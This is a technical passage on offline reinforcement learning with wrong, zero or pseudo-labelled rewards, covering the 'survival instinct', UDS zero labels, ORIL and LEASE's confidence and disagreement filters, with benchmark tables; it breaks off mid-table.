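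PSPI mostly behaved like ATAC, while IQL and CQL were less reliable. In the runs with wrong rewards, however, Li and colleagues also removed the recorded falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data. On Walker2d-medium, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and the original data, 2.1 with the true reward and the falls removed, and 2.0 with zero rewards and the falls removed, so its low score with zero rewards is little evidence about the effect of wrong rewards. Removing the falls also lowered IQL's true-reward score on that dataset from 78.4 to 39.3. The comparison is fair for ATAC, because removing the falls changed its true-reward scores by less than 6 points on the Hopper and Walker2d datasets in the table.

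A second caveat applies to every algorithm except the Decision Transformer. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and each kind of reward, by running the policies in the simulator and keeping the settings with the best true score. A designer who lacks the true reward can't tune the settings this way and would probably get worse results.

### Why staying within the data can be enough

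The explanation starts with pessimism, which means assuming the worst about anything outside the data. Suppose a negated reward gives −1 for every step that a walking robot stays upright, and the data contain no falls. With $\gamma=0.99$, staying upright forever is worth −100. Under the settings that Li and colleagues used for ATAC and PSPI, the lowest value a pessimistic learner can assign to a fall is −200. A step that leads to a fall is then worth $-1+0.99\times(-200)=-199$, so the learner keeps the robot upright even though the reward penalises staying upright. An online learner with the same reward would soon discover that falling ends the penalties.

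The same arithmetic shows why the recorded falls had to be removed. A recorded fall ends the episode after one more penalty, so its value is −1, which is much better than −100, and a learner trained on data that includes falls would learn to fall. Removing them therefore gives the learner information about the task, even if every reward in the data is zero.

Li and colleagues call this tendency to remain within the data a "survival instinct", and they describe it as a constrained problem. Let $\tilde r$ be whatever reward the data contain, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 for pairs that never occur in the data and 0 for all others. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

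$$\max_\pi\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le 0,$$

which means that it looks for the highest recorded reward among policies that never leave the data. They prove this for ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not for IQL or CQL.

Whether the resulting policy is any good depends on the data. Li and colleagues say that a dataset has a positive bias of $1/\epsilon$, with respect to some set of possible rewards, if

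$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi)\le\epsilon+O(\delta)$$

for every reward $\tilde r$ in the set and every policy $\pi$ that solves the constrained problem to within $\delta$. In words, any policy that stays in the data and does well by the recorded reward is also nearly the best by the true reward. The bias is infinite when $\epsilon=0$. Their main theorem combines the two parts. If the data contain everything that the best policy does, and the algorithm is pessimistic enough, the learned policy's true return falls short of the best by at most $\epsilon$ plus a term that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. The theorem also limits the probability that the policy ever leaves the data.

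A standard identity shows how a dataset can have this property:

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ first and following the best policy afterwards, so the bracket is the value lost by taking $a$ instead of the best action. If this loss is at most 0.01 for every recorded action, a policy that stays within the data loses at most $0.01/0.01=1$, out of a possible 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This bound does not depend on the recorded reward $\tilde r$. In the earlier example of the odd manoeuvre, by contrast, each repetition loses 0.2 if it doesn't affect later states. A policy that only repeated the manoeuvre would stay within the data but lose 20 of a possible 50.

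Good average behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for positive bias. The Hopper-medium data have a positive bias even though the policy that produced them scores only 44, because its bad episodes end early and a learner can stay within the data for long only by hopping well. An expert who very rarely does something terrible produces data that are fine for imitation, because the imitator will also do it very rarely. But those data have no positive bias, since a wrong reward can lead an offline RL learner to choose the terrible action every time.

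The survival instinct also differs from imitation. Li and colleagues show this in a small grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid, where the recording stops whenever the agent touches lava. Pessimistic value iteration reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, while imitation failed. An imitator takes individual actions that appear in the data even when they lead to places where the data end, whereas the pessimistic learner plans ahead to avoid those places.

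### Estimating the bias, and the price of diverse data

The definition involves every policy that stays in the data, so nobody can check it directly. Li and colleagues propose an estimate based on training the same algorithm with each of the three wrong rewards:

$$\text{estimated bias}=\frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^*-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}$$

The three $J$s are the true returns of the resulting policies, and $\hat J^*$ is an estimate of the best possible return. For example, we can use ATAC's normalised scores as the returns and the expert's score, 100, as $\hat J^*$. On Hopper-medium the worst of the three scores is 91.5, so the estimate is $100/8.5\approx 11.8$. On Hopper-medium-replay the worst is 48.1, so the estimate is $100/51.9\approx 1.9$. On Hopper-expert all three scores exceed 100, so the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite.

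The estimate compares the results of training on wrong rewards with the best possible return, not with what the algorithm achieves on the same data with the true reward. It is about 1.7 for HalfCheetah-medium and 1.9 for Hopper-medium-replay, but negating the rewards lowers ATAC's score by only 10 points on the first dataset and by 53 on the second. HalfCheetah-medium has a low estimate largely because ATAC scores far below the expert on that dataset with any reward. The gap between the true-reward score and the wrong-reward scores is a better measure of how much the reward matters. Both calculations need the true reward and a simulator, so they are useful for choosing benchmarks but not for checking a hospital's records.

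Researchers usually want offline data to be as varied as possible, because wide coverage raises the best return a learner can reach. Li and colleagues point out that variety also makes the learner more sensitive to reward errors. With true rewards, ATAC scores 101.5 on Hopper-medium-replay and 84.8 on the less varied Hopper-medium. With negated rewards, it scores 48.1 and 91.5 respectively. Varied data allow many policies that stay within the data, and the learner uses the reward to choose among them. The error identity supports this explanation, since a policy's occupancy can then differ more from the behaviour policy's without leaving the data.

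This result is a concern for anyone who labels a large unlabelled dataset with a reward model, because they add the unlabelled records for wider coverage, and wider coverage makes the quality of the labels important. However, the two Hopper datasets differ in quality as well as variety (the behaviour in the medium-replay data scores only 15 on average), so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

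### Removing unsafe transitions

If the boundary of the data influences the policy this much, a designer can shape behaviour by deleting records. Li and colleagues tried this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a point or a car must, for example, push an object or reach a goal. Unsafe steps in these tasks carry a cost. They removed every transition with a non-zero cost, then ran ATAC and PSPI unchanged on the rest. They compared the results with those of the best published offline safety method for each task. Those methods train on all the data and are given both the costs and the permitted total.

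ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine of the 16 datasets and PSPI on six, compared with seven for the best published methods. That is a good result for such a crude filter, although ATAC earned less reward than the comparison method on 11 datasets. The filter failed badly on the four circle tasks, where ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit. The published methods also exceeded the limit on three of these tasks, and Li and colleagues suspect that safe policies are hard to learn from the circle data. Their theory requires a safe policy that stays within the filtered data, and deleting records can't create one. They call these results preliminary, and each rests on three training runs.

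The same mechanism does harm when every recorded trajectory reflects a prejudice or a bad habit, because a pessimistic learner will stay close to that behaviour even with correct rewards. Relabelling the data won't easily fix this, and Li and colleagues recommend collecting the data more carefully.

### How accurate a reward model has to be

Zero and negated rewards are extreme cases. In practice the reward usually comes from a model that is partly right, and Konyushkova and colleagues examined how the quality of such a model relates to the quality of the policy. Their models had to recognise the steps at which a simulated robot arm had completed its task. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to model quality because the numbers of successful and unsuccessful steps were so unequal. They therefore used precision (the share of predicted successes that are real), the F-score (which combines precision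 with recall, the share of real successes that the model finds) and the area under the precision-recall curve, all calculated on 59 to 101 additional annotated episodes per task.

All three measures correlated with the policy's return, and reward models with very high scores reliably produced good policies. Low scores were less informative. In a task where the arm had to insert an object, some models with low scores on all three measures still led to useful policies. It was hard to predict which of the models with intermediate scores would give the best policy. The rewards did contribute something, since plain imitation of the successful demonstrations reached only a third to two thirds of the score that the offline learner achieved with true rewards.

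The amount of reward error that could be tolerated also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the experiments used critic-regularised regression (CRR), which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with high estimated value. Its performance with a learned reward was close to its performance with the true one. D4PG, which moves the policy directly towards actions with high estimated value, scored reasonably well on two of the four tasks with the true reward but failed on all four with the learned one. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that reward errors affect CRR's policy less because CRR uses rewards only to weight its imitation. They regard this as an intuition that needs more testing, and the comparison used only one learned reward model per task.

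### Reading benchmark scores

A method may therefore score well with a learned reward because the reward model is good, or because any reward would work on that dataset. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* raised this problem in 2021. A later version of the same work, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), tested 17 datasets from D4RL. It replaced all rewards with zero or with the dataset's average reward, then trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), another weighted form of imitation. On Hopper-medium, the average return was 1,152 with true rewards and 1,193 with a constant reward. Uninformative rewards removed 20 per cent or more of the possible improvement on only five datasets. The largest losses came in two mazes, where the recorded agent travels between random points and only the reward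 identifies the destination. In the medium-sized maze, the return fell from 135 to about 30.

Part of this apparent robustness comes from the algorithm. Shin and colleagues prove that AWR becomes plain imitation when all rewards are zero, and on some datasets it gained little over imitation even with the true rewards. On HalfCheetah-medium, its return with the true rewards corresponds to a normalised score of about 35, below the 42 that Li and colleagues' imitation policy achieved. When AWR makes so little use of correct rewards, replacing them with wrong ones can do little harm. The Decision Transformer may have been robust in Li and colleagues' experiments for the same reason, since its score on Hopper-medium stayed between 62 and 64 whatever the reward.

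DTR, the transformer-based method for preventing false stitching, got much of its lead over IQL from Hopper-medium. Without any reward information, ATAC scores 94.0 on that dataset, slightly more than DTR did with learned rewards, and IQL scores 53.1, slightly more than it did with learned rewards. DTR may still handle reward errors better than IQL, but its lead on Hopper-medium is weak evidence that it does.

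Li and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating an offline algorithm also train it on wrong rewards, to show how much of the score depends on the reward. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, responded by building new datasets on which good policies should be hard to learn without good rewards. For eight Meta-World tasks, they recorded everything an online agent did during training. They then trained reward models on comparisons made by a script with access to the true reward, and used IQL as the offline RL algorithm.

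The reward matters a great deal on these data. Averaged over the eight tasks, IQL succeeded 86 per cent of the time with true rewards and 40 per cent with a standard reward model trained on 500 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised this only to 44 per cent. Choi and colleagues' method places each new segment in a ranked list, which yields many more pairs from the same number of comparisons. It also changes the formula that turns rewards into preference probabilities. With this method, IQL succeeded 75 per cent of the time using 500 comparisons and 83 per cent using 1,000.

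One task, closing a box, appears in both sets of experiments. On Li and colleagues' data, which came from a scripted expert and noisy copies of it, IQL succeeded 58 per cent of the time with true rewards and 54 per cent with zero rewards. On Choi and colleagues' data, it succeeded 93 per cent of the time with true rewards and 10 per cent with the standard reward model and 500 comparisons. The two studies also tested their policies differently. In addition, Li and colleagues marked each success as the end of the episode, which they say gives Meta-World data a positive bias. Without that marker, successful and failed episodes all run for 500 steps.

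## What happens when machine-made labels are used unfiltered

When the reward matters to the outcome, the policy depends on labels that mostly come from a model. In one of Yu and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 recorded steps had true rewards and a million had none, so a reward model would supply about 99% of the labels. The simplest approach is to use all of the model's labels without filtering them.

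### How wrong labels multiply

The problems start when the reward model extrapolates beyond its labelled data. Suppose the labelled records show a robot moving at up to 1 metre per second, with a reward equal to its speed. A linear model fitted to these records predicts a reward of 3 at 3 metres per second, even if the robot falls over at that speed and its true reward is 0.

Wrong labels can also outnumber true ones. A model that mislabels 5 per cent of a million steps produces 50,000 wrong labels, five times the number of true labels in Yu and colleagues' experiment. These mistakes tend to cluster, since a model usually errs in the same way on similar records. More data would average out random noise, but not a mistake shared by all the records in a region.

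If the model labels the data only once, its labelling errors at least stay fixed. In self-training, the model also learns from its own labels, often over several rounds. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) applies this method to language-model reward models. In each round, the current model labels every unlabelled comparison, keeps the labels whose probability exceeds a threshold, and trains on them together with the original labels. A wrong label can in principle change, because each round replaces the model's previous labels, but the model that makes the new labels has already trained on the old ones.

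Retraining on these labels can make a preference model more confident without giving it any new evidence. If the model gives one segment a 60 per cent chance of being preferred, the pseudo-label turns this into a definite preference, and training then pushes the probability towards 100 per cent. If the model favoured the wrong segment, this increases its error. A threshold of 85 per cent would reject this pair at first, but training on similar pairs that passed may raise its probability above the threshold in the next round. A regression model without a ridge penalty would not change when retrained on its own predictions, because its current weights already fit them exactly.

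The risk grows when the policy generates the new data. In LEASE, Liu and colleagues' method for learning from preferences, the current policy acts inside a learned model of the environment to produce new pairs of segments. The reward model labels these pairs and periodically retrains on them, while the policy continues to train on the updated rewards. A policy tends to move towards behaviour that the reward model overrates, so a growing share of the new pairs can come from regions where the reward model is wrong. Human labels for these pairs would correct the reward model, but LEASE retrains it on the labels it produced itself.

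### A bound on the damage

Liu and colleagues bound the effect of wrong pseudo-labels on the reward model. Let $\eta$ be an upper limit on the share of pseudo-labels that are wrong, and let $\Omega$ be the largest possible loss on a single comparison. Write $\hat{\mathcal L}_u$ for the average loss on the pseudo-labelled pairs and $\mathcal L_u$ for what that average would be with the true labels. Then

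$$\big|\hat{\mathcal L}_u-\mathcal L_u\big|\le\eta\,\Omega .$$

The proof is short. A correct pseudo-label contributes the same loss to both averages, and a wrong one changes the loss on its pair by at most $\Omega$. Liu and colleagues then bound the reward model's expected loss on new comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal L\;\le\;\hat{\mathcal L}+\eta\,\Omega+4\hat{\mathfrak R}+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}} .$$

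Here $\hat{\mathcal L}$ is the training loss, $N_l$ and $N_u$ are the numbers of labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs, and $\hat{\mathfrak R}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily this type of model can fit random labels.

Adding pseudo-labels shrinks the last term but leaves $\eta\Omega$ in place. With 100 true labels and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.41, and adding 9,900 pseudo-labels reduces it to 0.04. On three tasks with a simulated hand, about 85 per cent of LEASE's pseudo-labels were correct before any filtering, so $\eta$ was about 0.15. If the model never gives either segment a probability below 1 per cent, $\Omega$ is 4.6 and $\eta\Omega$ is about 0.67, which exceeds the 0.37 reduction in the last term. Pseudo-labels may still be worthwhile, because the complexity term usually falls with more data too, but beyond some point adding more of them helps almost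 not at all unless they are also more accurate.

The bound assumes that every wrong label has the largest possible effect on the loss, but the actual effect depends on the model's confidence. Under the Bradley-Terry model, swapping the label on a pair changes its loss by the difference between the two segments' total rewards. This difference is 0.4 when the model is 60 per cent confident and 4.6, about eleven times as large, when it is 99 per cent confident. The proof also assumes that all the pairs are drawn independently from the distribution on which the model will be evaluated. Pairs generated by a changing policy violate this assumption, so the bound accounts for wrong labels but not for the drift towards regions where the model is weak.

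Liu and colleagues also trained a version of LEASE without its filter. On two medium-expert datasets, its predicted rewards fell into a narrow range and were less accurate than those of a model trained on the 100 original labels alone. The effect on the policies was much smaller. On four of the walking datasets, unfiltered pseudo-labels changed CQL's score by −1.4 to +1.6 points compared with using only the 100 labels. IQL's score rose by 0.9 points on one of these datasets and fell by 2.1 to 4.6 points on the other three.

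The losses may be small partly because scores were already low without the unfiltered labels. On HalfCheetah-medium-expert, IQL scored 91.0 with a reward model trained on 2,000 comparisons but only 59.1 with one trained on 100. The unfiltered labels lowered the 59.1 to 54.5.

### Labelling everything with the lowest reward

Yu and colleagues avoid using a reward model. Their method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), gives every unlabelled step the lowest possible reward, keeps the true rewards on the labelled steps, and trains an offline learner on both. If the reward scale is shifted so that the lowest reward is zero, every pseudo-label is zero.

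Their main theorem compares the learned policy $\pi$ with $\pi_b$, the behaviour policy of the combined data. Let $f(s,a)$ be the share of a pair's records that have true labels. The average label on that pair is then $f r$, so the reward error is $-(1-f)r$. With high probability,

$$J_r(\pi)\ge J_r(\pi_b)-\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}(d^b-d^\pi)(1-f)\,r}_{\text{reward bias}}-\underbrace{O\Big(\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\sqrt{\frac{D(s)}{n(s)}}}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}D(\pi,\pi_b)}_{\text{policy improvement}}$$

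The reward bias is the error term from the earlier identity, with the zero-label error substituted in. If the labelled steps are a random sample of all the steps, $f$ is the same everywhere and the labels are the true rewards multiplied by a constant. Policies are still ranked correctly, so the bias does no harm. The bias is small when the unlabelled behaviour is poor, because its true rewards are already near zero.

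Sampling error comes from having few records of each state. $n(s)$ is the number of records of state $s$, and $D(s)$ measures how far the policy departs from the data there. If the policy always takes an action that appears in a tenth of those records, $D(s)=9$. A hundred times more data reduces sampling error about tenfold. Sampling error grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, while the reward bias grows only in proportion to the horizon, so Yu and colleagues expect zero labels to be most useful in long tasks with a lot of unlabelled data.

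The last term is the improvement the learner finds in the data. A conservative learner's objective subtracts a penalty, weighted by $\alpha$, for departing from the recorded behaviour. The learner departs only if the learned return rises by at least as much as the penalty, so the penalty is a lower bound on the apparent gain.

The guarantee is only relative to the combined data. If someone adds a million random steps to 10,000 expert steps, $\pi_b$ is close to random, so a policy can beat it and still do worse than one trained on the expert steps alone.

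### Why an error in one direction is safer

Zero labels can be very inaccurate, but they never overestimate a reward. To see why this helps, let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest learned return and $\pi^*$ the one with the highest true return. Then

$$J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\hat\pi)\le\big[J_r(\pi^*)-J_{\hat r}(\pi^*)\big]+\big[J_{\hat r}(\hat\pi)-J_r(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the labels underrate the best policy, and the second is how much they overrate the chosen one. Optimisation tends to make the second bracket large. When the labels are zero, the second bracket can't be positive, so the chosen policy is always at least as good as the labels suggest. A reward model makes errors in both directions, so it doesn't guarantee this. Yu and colleagues make the same argument in terms of the reward bias.

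The first bracket remains and can be very large. If the best policy earns 0.8 per step at $\gamma=0.99$ and all the records of its behaviour are unlabelled, labelling them zero reduces its estimated return from 80 to 0. The protection also depends on using a low enough label. In an experiment with several walking tasks, Yu and colleagues used the lowest reward recorded for the target task, which is still too high for any unlabelled step whose true reward was lower.

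### Zero labels against predicted rewards

Yu and colleagues compared zero labels with labels from a trained reward model, using CQL as the underlying algorithm. In each case below, the labelled data were 10,000 steps from an expert. In AntMaze, a D4RL task, a four-legged robot earns a reward only for reaching a goal in a maze. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels | Predicted rewards | True rewards |
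|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 77.1 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, medium | 77.1 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 64.6 |
| AntMaze, medium maze | 17.2 | 82.7 | 0.0 | 83.1 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 0.7 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 50.2 |

Predicted rewards did worse than discarding the unlabelled data in every row. Zero labels helped greatly in the mazes, where nearly every step earns zero reward. On Hopper, zero labels added only 1.5 points with random data and lowered the score by about 13 points with medium data. True rewards lowered the medium-data score by almost as much, so the added data itself caused most of that drop.

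Zero labels can work even when they are wrong. On four Meta-World tasks (opening and closing a door and a drawer), about 60 per cent of the unlabelled data succeeded at the target task. CQL succeeded 56 per cent of the time with zero labels, compared with 41 per cent with predicted rewards and 33 per cent with the labelled data alone. When Yu and colleagues filtered the unlabelled data so that only 5 per cent of it succeeded, the zero labels became almost entirely correct, but the policy's success rate fell to 21 per cent. Useful behaviour in the data evidently mattered more than the accuracy of the labels.

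Zero labels also failed in some tests. With 10,000 labelled medium Hopper steps and a million unlabelled random steps, training with zero labels scored 9.9, compared with 28.7 for training on the labelled steps alone and 38.9 for training on all the steps with true rewards. Yu and colleagues improve on zero labels in most of their tests by also reweighting the unlabelled data.

In *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with IQL as the underlying algorithm, using 50,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled steps. Predicted rewards beat zero rewards on seven of their ten Hopper and Walker2d datasets. The gaps were largest where the labelled and unlabelled data differed in quality.

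| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Zero labels | Predicted rewards | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d, random | expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 15.8 |
| Hopper, expert | random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 18.1 |
| Walker2d, expert | random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 22.6 |

Results from both studies favour zero labels when the labelled data are expert and the unlabelled data are random, but they conflict in the reverse case. With random labelled data and expert unlabelled data on Hopper, zero labels scored 4.3 in Hu and colleagues' experiment and 95.9 in Yu and colleagues'.

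### What might explain the conflict

The proportions of the two kinds of data probably explain much of this gap. Yu and colleagues kept the 10,000 random labelled steps fixed and varied the amount of expert data. Zero labels scored 10.0 with 10,000 expert steps, 81.8 with 100,000 and 97.0 with a million. The only positive rewards here are on random behaviour. They can draw the policy towards that behaviour when half the data are random, but when only one step in a hundred is random, a conservative learner stays close to the expert behaviour in the rest of the data, much as expected from the "survival instinct". A third of Hu and colleagues' data were random, which is nearer to the setting where zero labels scored 10.0.

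Hu and colleagues blame the size of the error itself. They show that the average absolute error of zero labels is

$$\frac{N_U}{N_L+N_U}\;\mathbb E_{\mathcal D_U}\big[|r(s,a)|\big],$$

where $N_L$ and $N_U$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled steps. The error doesn't disappear as the dataset grows, and it is largest when the unlabelled behaviour is good. But as Yu and colleagues added expert data, the fraction in this formula rose from 0.5 to 0.99, nearly doubling the average error, while the score rose from 10 to 97. Average error is therefore a poor guide to the result, as the error identity would suggest.

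The underlying RL algorithm probably matters as well. Hu and colleagues tested the same four door and drawer tasks, with data that followed the same earlier setup as Yu and colleagues' data. Under IQL, the average return was 57 with zero labels and 106 with predicted rewards, the opposite of the ranking under CQL. The ranking also reversed on AntMaze tasks with several goals. These comparisons don't isolate the algorithm's effect, because the two groups wrote their own reward models and measured performance differently on the door and drawer tasks.

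IQL's results with the true rewards are also strange. On Hopper with random labelled and expert unlabelled data, it scored 40.1 with true rewards and 84.7 with predicted ones. CQL scored 71.9 with true rewards on only 10,000 steps of each kind. Predicted rewards can't be more accurate than the true ones, but they may have exaggerated the difference between expert and random behaviour, which would help IQL choose which actions to imitate. Labelling random data with zero reward exaggerates the same difference, and it also outperformed the true rewards when the labelled data were expert. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, the score of 84.7 is a poor measure of how well the model predicted rewards.

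How the reward model was trained also made a large difference. In Hu and colleagues' tests on the random-and-expert Hopper data, the score with predicted rewards was 42.4 after one pass through the labelled data, 57.8 after two and 84.8 after three. It ranged from 72.9 to 92.3 depending on the size of the network. Hu and colleagues also had more labelled data, with 50,000 steps compared with Yu and colleagues' usual 10,000. When Yu and colleagues doubled their expert labels to 20,000, with medium unlabelled data, the score with predicted rewards rose from 51.7 to 96.7. But the score with zero labels also rose, from 64.4 to 99.2, so much of the gain probably came from having more expert behaviour to learn from.

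### Keeping half the data away from the reward model

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced offline reinforced imitation learning (ORIL), an earlier method that also used learned rewards successfully, with one precaution against overfitting. ORIL needs no reward labels. It starts from a small set of successful demonstrations and a large set of unlabelled episodes of mixed quality. The reward model learns to output 1 for states from the demonstrations and 0 for states from the unlabelled episodes, then assigns rewards to both sets for the offline learner.

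Some unlabelled episodes are successful, so some of the zero labels the model trains on are wrong. A large network can memorise which states came from which set and give a zero to every unlabelled state, including the successful ones. Żołna and colleagues therefore train the reward model on a random half of the unlabelled episodes, while the policy and Q-function learn from all of them. The model has not memorised the other half, so its predictions there have to depend on what the states look like. They report that this split was enough to prevent overconfident reward estimates.

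ORIL also corrects for successful episodes among the unlabelled ones. If a share $q$ of states are successes, the unlabelled data are a mixture of successes and failures. The loss on failures can then be estimated by taking the loss on the unlabelled data and subtracting the part due to successes:

$$\mathcal L=q\,\mathbb E_{E}[-\log\hat r]+\mathbb E_{U}[-\log(1-\hat r)]-q\,\mathbb E_{E}[-\log(1-\hat r)],$$

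where $E$ stands for the demonstrations and $U$ for the unlabelled data. Żołna and colleagues set $q$ to 0.5 throughout.

They compared ORIL with "flat" rewards, which are 1 for every demonstration step and 0 for all others. This is close to UDS's zero labelling, except that UDS keeps the true rewards on the labelled data. They trained the policies with CRR, the weighted form of imitation that Konyushkova and colleagues also used. In a task where a simulated arm slides a block, flat rewards gave a return of 58 and a learned reward with the split gave 173. Adding the correction for hidden successes raised this to 214, compared with 312 for true rewards. On a stacking task, the four returns were 208, 232, 257 and 300, in the same order.

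These results are consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that learned rewards can work better than all-zero rewards when the underlying algorithm imitates recorded actions. They don't show how much the split contributed, because the version with the split also trained its reward model on randomly altered images to discourage memorisation. The reward model also still labels the half of the data it was trained on. Training a second model on the other half, and using each model to label only the episodes it wasn't trained on, would remove this overlap.

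## Filtering labels and choosing transitions

A designer can remove doubtful pseudo-labels before training the reward model on them, and can leave out some transitions, whatever their labels, before training the policy. These are different decisions because a transition can be harmful even if its label is correct, or useful even if its label is wrong, as Yu and colleagues found in their Hopper and door-and-drawer experiments.

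### Two thresholds for a pseudo-label

LEASE, the method that generates its own preference pairs, has a filter for labels. Liu and colleagues train three reward models on the same human comparisons. For each generated pair of segments, they compute the average probability $p$ that the three models give to the pseudo-label, and the standard deviation $\tau$ of the three probabilities. A pair passes if

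$$p>\kappa_p\quad\text{and}\quad\tau<\kappa_\tau .$$

Liu and colleagues tested confidence thresholds $\kappa_p$ of 0.85 and 0.95 and disagreement thresholds $\kappa_\tau$ of 0.05 and 0.08. If the three models give probabilities of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, the average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.02, so the pair passes at a confidence threshold of 0.85. Probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72 have the same average, but the pair fails because their standard deviation of about 0.13 is above both disagreement thresholds.

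LEASE applies this filter inside the loop described earlier, in which the policy generates pairs in a learned environment and the reward model periodically retrains on them. Before the loop starts, LEASE trains seven models of the environment on the recorded transitions and keeps the best five. At each retraining, the reward models train on the human comparisons plus the generated pairs that pass both thresholds.

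The reward model's loss averages the human comparisons and the generated pairs that pass the filter separately, then adds the two averages. With 100 human comparisons and 10,000 generated pairs, each human comparison therefore counts a hundred times as much as each pseudo-label. This weighting limits the damage from wrong pseudo-labels even without the filter.

### What the filter gained

The filter should lower the share of wrong pseudo-labels, which is $\eta$ in Liu and colleagues' bound on the damage. They measured the percentage of correct pseudo-labels on three simulated-hand tasks.

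| Filter | Pen | Door | Hammer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| Disagreement only | 86.7 | 86.0 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Confidence only | 85.9 | 87.8 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| Both | 87.3 | 89.3 | 85.5 | 87.4 |

Using both thresholds raises average label accuracy by two percentage points and removes about one in seven wrong labels. Liu and colleagues write that accuracy improved by 4.5, 2.8 and 6.9 per cent on the three tasks, but their table shows gains of 0.5, 3.4 and 1.9 percentage points over no filtering.

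The next table gives the resulting policies' normalised scores on the walking tasks. Crowd workers provided the human labels. Liu and colleagues used the first 100 of a set of 2,000 comparisons and took the scores for the full set from the group that had collected it.

| Backbone and dataset | 100 labels only | With unfiltered pseudo-labels | With filtered pseudo-labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
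| CQL, Walker2d-medium | 77.4 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
| CQL, Walker2d-medium-expert | 77.7 | 77.4 | 98.6 | 92.8 |
| CQL, Hopper-medium | 55.8 | 54.4 | 56.5 | 54.7 |
| CQL, Hopper-medium-expert | 53.6 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 57.4 |
| CQL, HalfCheetah-medium | 43.5 | 43.4 | 43.5 | 43.4 |
| CQL, HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 48.3 | 49.9 | 53.2 | 62.7 |
| IQL, Walker2d-medium | 71.8 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 78.4 |
| IQL, Walker2d-medium-expert | 105.2 | 105.3 | 108.1 | 109.4 |
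| IQL, Hopper-medium | 56.7 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 50.8 |
| IQL, Hopper-medium-expert | 56.0 | 53.9 | 55.9 | 94.3 |
| IQL, HalfCheetah-medium | 42.2 | 42.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| IQL, HalfCheetah-medium-expert | 59.1 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 91.0 |

Adding unfiltered pseudo-labels to the 100 labels lowered the score in seven of the twelve cases and raised it in five.

Filtering beat not filtering in every row, by 5.6 per cent on average. Much of that average comes from one row, CQL on Walker2d-medium-expert, where the score rose from 77.4 to 98.6. The three training runs for the higher score had a standard deviation of 18.1 points, so the size of this gain is very uncertain. Without that row, the average improvement is about 3.7 per cent.

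Compared with using no pseudo-labels, filtered pseudo-labels added only about a point on average with IQL and slightly lowered both Hopper scores. With CQL they added about five points, but most of this again comes from Walker2d-medium-expert. Liu and colleagues also ran the other group's code on the same 100 labels, with CQL and no pseudo-labels. It averaged 62.8, compared with 64.4 for LEASE, but on the five datasets other than Walker2d-medium-expert it was marginally ahead, 58.0 to 57.6.

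Filtered pseudo-labels were a poor substitute for more human labels when IQL was the backbone. Liu and colleagues report an average of 66.4 for LEASE on the six walking datasets (the scores in the table average 66.0), compared with 77.9 for 2,000 human labels. Nearly all of the gap comes from Hopper-medium-expert and HalfCheetah-medium-expert. They attribute this gap to the narrow range of behaviour in the expert data, which also makes the generated pairs less varied. Filtering can't add variety because it only removes pairs. Liu and colleagues warn that stricter thresholds leave fewer and less varied pairs, which can make the reward model worse even as the labels become more accurate.

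On some of the other datasets, better labels would not have raised the scores. With the other group's code, CQL scored 56.6 on Hopper-medium with 100 human comparisons, 55.8 with 500 and 55.6 with 1,000. Scores on HalfCheetah-medium and one of the door datasets changed just as little. These results fit the earlier finding that wrong rewards do little harm on some standard data. Similar scores on these datasets therefore don't show that filtered pseudo-labels are as good as human ones.

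LEASE did better on the hand tasks, where a script with access to the true reward supplied the comparisons. With IQL, it averaged 71.3 over six datasets, compared with about 67 using the 100 labels alone and 70.1 using 2,000 labels. Most of the gain came from the two pen datasets, where scores also varied most between runs.

The right thresholds differed from task to task. Liu and colleagues tried all four combinations with CQL on two datasets.

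| Confidence, disagreement thresholds | Walker2d-medium | Pen, expert data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.05 | 78.4 | 127.0 |
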